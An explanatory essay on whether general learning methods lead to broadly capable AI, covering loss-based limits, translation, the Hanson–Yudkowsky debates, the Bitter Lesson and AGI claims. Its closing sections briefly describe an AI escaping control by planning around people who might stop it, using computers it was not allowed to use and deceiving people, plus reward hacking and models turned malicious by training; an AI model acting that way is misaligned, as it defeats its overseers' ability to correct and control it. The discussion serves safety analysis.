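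Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found from OpenAI's figures that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the measurement might have produced this pattern. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but points out that perplexity barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Epoch's index rose faster during those years than before. Perplexity did not reflect most of the progress in this period, because that progress came from reinforcement learning and from reasoning before answering.

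Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this the main objection in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. IT之家 gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
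|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

These figures also limit how we can interpret the common factor. Ruan and colleagues' main analysis used models trained only to predict text, whose ability rose with the computation used to train them. Reinforcement learning has since weakened that link, so the amount of text prediction in a model's training no longer explains its general level of ability.

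Kaplan also expects developers to find ways to game the number once it becomes a limit. They could rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also reports Anthropic's concern that companies could use a pause to find better training methods. Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including capability tests on fully trained models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies, and developers would wait before using a new model internally to help build its successor.

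## 2008 to 2026: the argument from general learning to broadly capable AI

Translation went from a separate program for each pair of languages to a single model, and then became one ability of models that also write software and prove theorems. Many people expect such models to keep broadening until they can do most of the work that people do. The reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A learning method that works in one domain also works in many others, with little changed except the data.
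2. One trained model can hold many domains at an acceptable cost in quality and computing.
3. As developers add parameters, data and training, a model can do more tasks and does them better.
4. Most valuable work is either learnable from data or feedback that developers can get, or similar enough to such work for skills to carry over.
5. Continued progress in machine learning therefore tends towards AI that can do most valuable work.

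The conclusion describes a tendency and sets no date. It assumes that developers keep paying for larger models and that governments let them. The argument also needs all four premises to be true. Someone who gives each an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the four together only 41%. But the conclusion could still be true if a premise is false, for instance if a large collection of specialized systems produced the same result.

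### What translation supports

| Premise | Evidence from translation | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One method, many domains | The same network design learned every pair of languages with enough data, and the Transformer went on to learn parsing | Whether the method works where examples are scarce |
| 2. One model, many domains | A single model translated 102 languages to and from English | Whether unrelated domains can share a model as cheaply |
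| 3. Growth with scale | Larger models recovered much of the quality that sharing had cost the largest languages | Whether growth continues, and for which skills |
| 4. Most work is within reach | Very little | Nearly everything |

Translation supports the second premise best. Longpre and colleagues estimated that a model needs to be only 1.4 times as large to serve four times as many languages equally well, although it needs more total data.

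It is hardly relevant to the fourth, because translation is unusually easy to learn from data. People had already produced millions of examples for other reasons, each sentence is short, and a human translation shows what a good answer looks like. By contrast, a manager may reorganize a hospital ward only once in several years, the results take months to appear, and no record shows what a different plan would have achieved. Even machine translation is much worse when data is scarce, as it is for most of the world's 7,000 languages.

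Reinforcement learning extends the method to more tasks because it can replace examples with an automatic check of the answer. This helps explain why AI advanced so quickly in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. The fourth premise is harder to defend for work that has neither examples nor a quick check.

A sceptic could go further and count all 10,506 translation directions between 103 languages as one domain, because each involves producing a text with the same meaning in another language. On this view, the multilingual translators learned variations on a single task. That seems right about Google's 2016 system, and its zero-shot translation from Portuguese into Spanish is no evidence that a translator could learn chemistry.

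Later systems provide the evidence that one model can handle unrelated domains. General-purpose models overtook dedicated translators at WMT, so breadth had not made them worse at translation than the specialists, though it made each translation more expensive. Handling many domains is still easier than transferring skills between them, and the fourth premise depends on such transfer wherever data is missing. The evidence for transfer is mixed, as the experiments with training on mathematics showed.

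### A few general methods or many tools

People argued about this long before such models existed. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, a program specialized for chess, beat the world champion. Days later, the economist Robin Hanson asked in *Is Software Generality Overrated?* how long the drawbacks of generality would delay software as broad as a human mind. He noted that even people cannot use much of their own generality.

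In 2008 Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, in a long exchange of blog posts. They disagreed most about whether a single AI might suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. In *Friendliness Factors* (2008), Hanson listed conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead of the rest. One was that quality depends on a few crucial design choices rather than many small ones.

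The same condition affects how AI becomes general. If a few insights into thinking are enough, a program that has them can learn law, chemistry and translation. But if each field needs its own tools and knowledge, AI broadens only as fast as someone supplies them.

Hanson took the second view, and called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. He argued that cells, ecosystems and economies need a lot of content as well as a good structure. Yudkowsky asked about human babies, who seem to do roughly what Hanson thought impossible. Hanson answered that a baby's genes already contain information about which patterns to look for, and that parents direct its attention and tell it many things. Yudkowsky thought that an AI could start with much less built in and learn the rest. Hanson expected that to fail unless the AI inherited much of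 what humanity had already worked out.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in 2011. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, his summary on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. Yudkowsky argued that the common factor in human test scores and humans' complete dominance over chimpanzees both suggested that a better general design gives an advantage everywhere. Hanson replied that the test scores could reflect something like overall brain chemistry, and that humans won by accumulating culture, with the help of language. He added that most innovation consists of many small improvements, and that most AI successes came when cheaper hardware let researchers run old methods more vigorously. His reply about test scores also fits language models, whose scores share a common factor that partly reflects how much computation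 went into training.

The dispute resumed in 2017 over AlphaGo Zero, the forerunner of AlphaZero. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and reached a superhuman level at Go after three days of playing against itself, without learning from human games. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky argued that DeepMind had discarded centuries of accumulated Go knowledge and got a stronger player. If the need for such knowledge was the barrier to rapid progress across many domains, he argued, it had proved a weak one. He conceded that AlphaGo was not a general AI.

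Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools with superhuman results, such as programs that sort lists, and that one more was little evidence that a few such tools would be enough for a whole economy. He proposed looking at how complex the broadest existing systems are. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he also said most of the value in tools lies in the more specific ones. Go was also a favourable example for Yudkowsky's argument because a program can play millions of games against itself under exact rules, while no simulator of that quality exists for medicine or diplomacy.

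The broadest systems built since then are language models, and they partly match what each man expected. Their design is simple and hardly varies by subject, with the same layers processing French, chemistry and program code. Hanson had thought someone might need to write an encyclopedia of logical facts for such a system, but nobody had to. However, the training text is the inheritance that Hanson said an AI would need. PaLM, for example, learned to translate partly from translations that people had put on the web. Cheaper hardware also mattered a great deal. On the first premise, this result favors Yudkowsky over Hanson. It does not settle whether one AI could suddenly outgrow all others, which depends on how easily rivals can copy an advance.

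### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known defence of the first premise. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew the lesson from 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first, but then progress levels off and a method that relies on more computation eventually overtakes their approach. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because researchers found the losing approach satisfying.

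His cases follow the same course. In chess, programs that relied on massive search beat those designed to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Neural networks, which had even less knowledge built in, later beat those statistical methods. In computer vision, researchers discarded hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

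Sutton's argument rests on the falling price of computing. If the price halves every 18 months, the same budget buys four times as much computation after three years, about the length of a research project, and roughly a thousand times as much after fifteen. Knowledge of the subject is one of the few ways to improve a program within three years, but over fifteen, improvement depends on whether the method can use a thousand times more computation. Sutton names search and learning as two kinds of method that can.

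Translation would have been a good example for the essay, though the essay does not use it. Statistical systems replaced handwritten rules, and neural networks later replaced the statistical systems. Vauquois's group spent years designing an interlingua by hand, while Google's network developed a partly shared representation that nobody had specified.

The lesson is about methods, so it supports the argument's first premise but gives little support to the second. The chess and Go programs, for example, could each play only one game. The lesson also generalizes from a handful of cases, and it depends on computing continuing to get cheaper or on developers spending more. "Less human knowledge" means less knowledge in the design. Language models have few built-in rules of grammar, but they train on more human writing than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes.

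### No free lunch

A set of theorems from 1997 might seem to rule out the first premise altogether. David Wolpert and William Macready considered programs that look for the best input to a function by trying one input after another. They proved that, averaged over all possible functions, every such program does equally well. For any two programs a and b,

Σ_f P(y | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(y | f, m, b)

where the sum covers every possible function f, and y is the series of values that a program finds in m different tries. Wolpert had published similar results for learning a year earlier.

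An example makes the version for learning easier to see. A program sees the first nine digits of a list of ten digits, each 0 or 1, and has to predict the last. Of the 1,024 possible lists, exactly two fit any given first nine digits, one ending in 0 and one ending in 1. Averaged over all the lists, every rule for predicting the last digit is therefore right half the time. Even after 010101010, predicting 1 does no better than predicting 0.

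The reply is that real-world data contain far more pattern than a typical list drawn from all possible lists. Nearly all long lists are noise, and no compression method can shorten even one in a thousand of them by more than ten digits, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long lists. Ordinary software usually compresses English text to less than half its size, and photographs and speech also contain a lot of pattern. In a world where patterns tend to continue, a program that predicts they will continue does better than one that doesn't. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence builds in this assumption by giving simpler environments more weight.

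So the theorems show that every successful learner relies on assumptions, but not that each domain needs different ones. Experiments have to determine whether text, pictures and robot movements share enough structure for one method to work on all three, and the Transformer's results in these domains suggest that they do.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, puts the point in practical terms. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better. This is reasonable, but it is a claim about limited resources and does not follow from the theorems. No developer needs a model that can do infinitely many tasks, and effort spent on one task can also help with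 another. In a translation model, for example, some of the training on Spanish improves Portuguese.

### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

In December 2025, LeCun said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people only think they are general. They are terrible at chess, for instance, because they lack the memory to explore a large tree of possible moves, he said. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agreed that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, but wrote that brains and today's AI models are approximately Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. In theory, he wrote, they can learn anything computable,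 given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems because their memory, time and attention are finite. With ten yes-or-no inputs, there are already 2^1024 possible functions with a yes-or-no output, which is a number with 309 digits. No brain could learn more than a tiny fraction of these functions, but almost none of them are useful to anyone.

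Hassabis and LeCun partly mean different things by generality. Hassabis means what a design could learn in principle, while LeCun means what a finite mind can actually do. Neither addresses the fourth premise. A home computer from 1985 could also run any program given enough time and memory, but it was not broadly capable. And a mind that can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems may still handle most of the ones people pay to have solved.

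LeCun also doubts that language models in particular can get there. If a model has a chance e of going wrong at each token, and one error spoils the answer, then

P(whole answer correct) = (1 − e)^n

for an answer of n tokens. With an error rate of 1%, an answer of 500 tokens would come out right only 0.7% of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines. If each line had carried a one-in-a-million chance of an uncorrected error, the whole would have been correct about once in 24 million attempts. In practice, software can check a proof as the model writes it, and the model can try again when a step fails. LeCun's formula is a better guide to work in which mistakes go unnoticed.

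At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said current systems were "nowhere near" human level, according to Fortune (2026). By October he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, whereas in December 2025 he had expected it to take five to ten, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In April 2026 he had named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems. Continual learning and memory matter for the fourth premise because people learn much of a job by doing it.

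### One generalist or many specialists

AI could learn to do most valuable work without one model doing all of it. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. Their example is AlphaFold, which DeepMind built solely to predict the shapes of proteins. They compare AI to living things, whose adaptations to one environment often make them less fit for another, and they also cite interference between tasks.

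They see no conflict with Sutton. As computing power grows, developers need to know less about proteins to build a good system, but the system still benefits from working only on proteins. The specialized translators of 2026 support this distinction. But most of them began as general language models, so a general model can be the cheapest starting point for a specialized one.

Goldfeder and colleagues also treat models with expert layers as a concession to specialization. That is a fair description of how such a model works internally, but it is still one model with many abilities, which is all the second premise requires. In place of AGI, they propose the goal of "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. Such an AI would satisfy the argument's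 conclusion. They object to the word "general" and to the idea that a single architecture will be enough.

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out the alternative in most detail in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He thought people too often pictured advanced AI as a single agent with plans of its own. AI research produces systems that perform tasks, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Each system gets a request, uses limited time and resources, and delivers a result. Drexler called the eventual outcome comprehensive AI services. These services would include developing new ones, so AI systems would help build a system for each new task. The collection would be general, and could even speed up its own improvement, without any one system having goals of its own.

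Translation was one of his examples. To translate well, a system needs broad knowledge of the world and of what people care about, but it can use that knowledge only to translate. A system can therefore know a lot without being able to do many different things.

Since 2019, developers have mostly trained a few large models rather than the thousands of separate systems Drexler described. A prompt specifies the task, so one expensive training run can serve every customer. Their products still resemble his services in some ways. A firm may use a general model only to sort invoices, with access to nothing else. But the same model can also write software and draft contracts, and only the prompt and the surrounding software restrict it to invoices. Drexler's framework is now more useful as advice on how to deploy AI than as a forecast of how companies would build it.

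### Is AI already general?

Some people think the argument's conclusion has largely come true. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that language models had achieved the most important parts of general intelligence. They compared the models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognize as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though it was slow and unreliable. They argued that the models were general in their topics, tasks, kinds of data and languages, and in their ability to learn from a prompt. As an example of generality across languages, they cited translation between language pairs that had no examples in the training data.

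They still consider a system that does many tasks narrow if engineers chose all of those tasks in advance. By that standard, Google's 2016 translator was narrow and GPT-3 was not, because a user could give GPT-3 a task that nobody at OpenAI had thought of.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagreed. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) placed the claim in a long line of premature announcements, and he has argued elsewhere that AI also needs machinery for manipulating symbols. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had tried to anticipate this kind of criticism by separating two objections. One is that a system built in the wrong way cannot count as intelligent, which they reject. The other is a prediction that such a system will fail at something, which can be tested. Many of these predictions have since proved wrong.

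Chollet's doubt is harder to dismiss because it concerns how efficiently a model learns, which skill alone does not show. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on his ARC-AGI-3 test with the organizers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Astra needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did, on average, in the results reported in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

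This considerably weakens the claim that such models cannot learn anything new efficiently. It does not fully meet Chollet's definition, which also counts the experience a system has before the test. The organizers said that a near-perfect score does not prove AGI, because their puzzle worlds are closed and predictable, unlike the real world.

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (February 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that it does. According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, they describe three tiers of evidence: ordinary conversation and basic literacy; expert performance, such as Olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary discovery. They judged that the leading models had met the first two tiers, and they did not require the third, which few humans ever achieve. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis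 nine months later is a plausible example of the third tier, although a mathematician guided the work.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical reply, objects that the article moves from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as though they were the same, and suggests that the question itself may be the bigger problem. Two claims from the following September illustrate this. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought "we're there". As AGI Society points out, neither gave a definition or a test.

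The argument from general learning does not need the word, because its conclusion is about how much valuable work AI can do. The general models of late 2026 can do much of it, including two-fifths of one collection of freelance projects at a professional standard. They remain much less reliable at physical work and at anything that takes months of learning on the job.

### Why safety researchers care

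Google's 2016 translator could cause harm by mistranslating the dosage on a medicine label, but it could not help anyone make a poison. General models gain dangerous abilities along with useful ones because both draw on much of the same knowledge. The chemistry a model uses to explain a paper to a student could also help a poisoner, and a model that finds security flaws for a company can also find them for a thief. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the underlying ability remains, and removing it would make the models worse at ordinary chemistry and programming.

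Developers also cannot list in advance everything a general model can do, whereas the makers of a translator could list every direction and test it. A general model's skills combine, and a thousand separate skills make 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig praise general models for doing tasks "the designers never envisioned", but such tasks are a problem for someone who has to certify a model as safe.

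Testers who check only what they expect a model to do can miss both abilities and failures. Translation research offers small examples of each. GPT-2 picked up some French that no one had planned for, and some multilingual translators did well on the language directions they were trained on but failed on others.

Finally, most scenarios in which people lose control of an AI require it to be competent at many things. It would have to notice that people might stop it, plan around them, operate computers it was not supposed to use, obtain money or hardware, and persuade or deceive people. AlphaZero is superhuman at chess but could do none of this. Much the same breadth makes a model commercially useful. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig discuss a proposed test in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into a million dollars online. It might research what sells, design a product, negotiate with a manufacturer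 by email and adjust its marketing as reviews come in. An AI that had escaped its developers' control would need most of those skills to support itself.

Such scenarios require wide competence, but wide competence alone does not cause them. Some serious dangers do not require it. For example, a narrow program that designs viruses would be dangerous in the hands of a terrorist. Breadth also helps with safety, because a model that understands ordinary language can follow an instruction such as "don't contact anyone outside the company", which a narrow optimizer could not interpret.

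### Capability and goals

The five steps do not cover what a broadly capable AI would try to do. LeCun thinks fears of superintelligence are misplaced and Yudkowsky thinks they are justified, but they agree that capability alone does not determine an AI's goals. According to The Decoder, LeCun says that being intelligent does not make something want to dominate. Yudkowsky told Hanson in 2008 that a mind more powerful than any other could still be friendly if it had no wish to kill people or order them around.

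LeCun and Yudkowsky draw opposite conclusions from the separation between intelligence and goals. LeCun finds it reassuring because intelligence doesn't force an AI to seek power. Yudkowsky's concern is that it doesn't force an AI to be kind either, so developers would have to give it the right values, and he thought that getting a single one wrong could turn a utopia into a dystopia. The separation alone supports neither conclusion. Choosing between them requires evidence about which goals, if any, actual training methods produce. One piece of evidence is the finding that training on insecure code can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations, which shows that bad conduct, like skill, can spread across domains in a broad model.

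Hanson separated two worries that people tend to merge when they talk about "friendly AI". One is how the winners of a race to build AI will treat the losers. The other is whether the AI will cooperate with its makers or rebel. Yudkowsky immediately said that the second was his main concern. Hanson thought that developers had fairly strong reasons to avoid a rebellion, and that the most likely cause of failure was people overestimating their control over an AI. He asked why developers could not test and monitor AI systems as they passed through roughly human levels of ability, and slow down when necessary. Yudkowsky had already said that testing was not a solution, because the AI would later act in circumstances that differed from those of the test.
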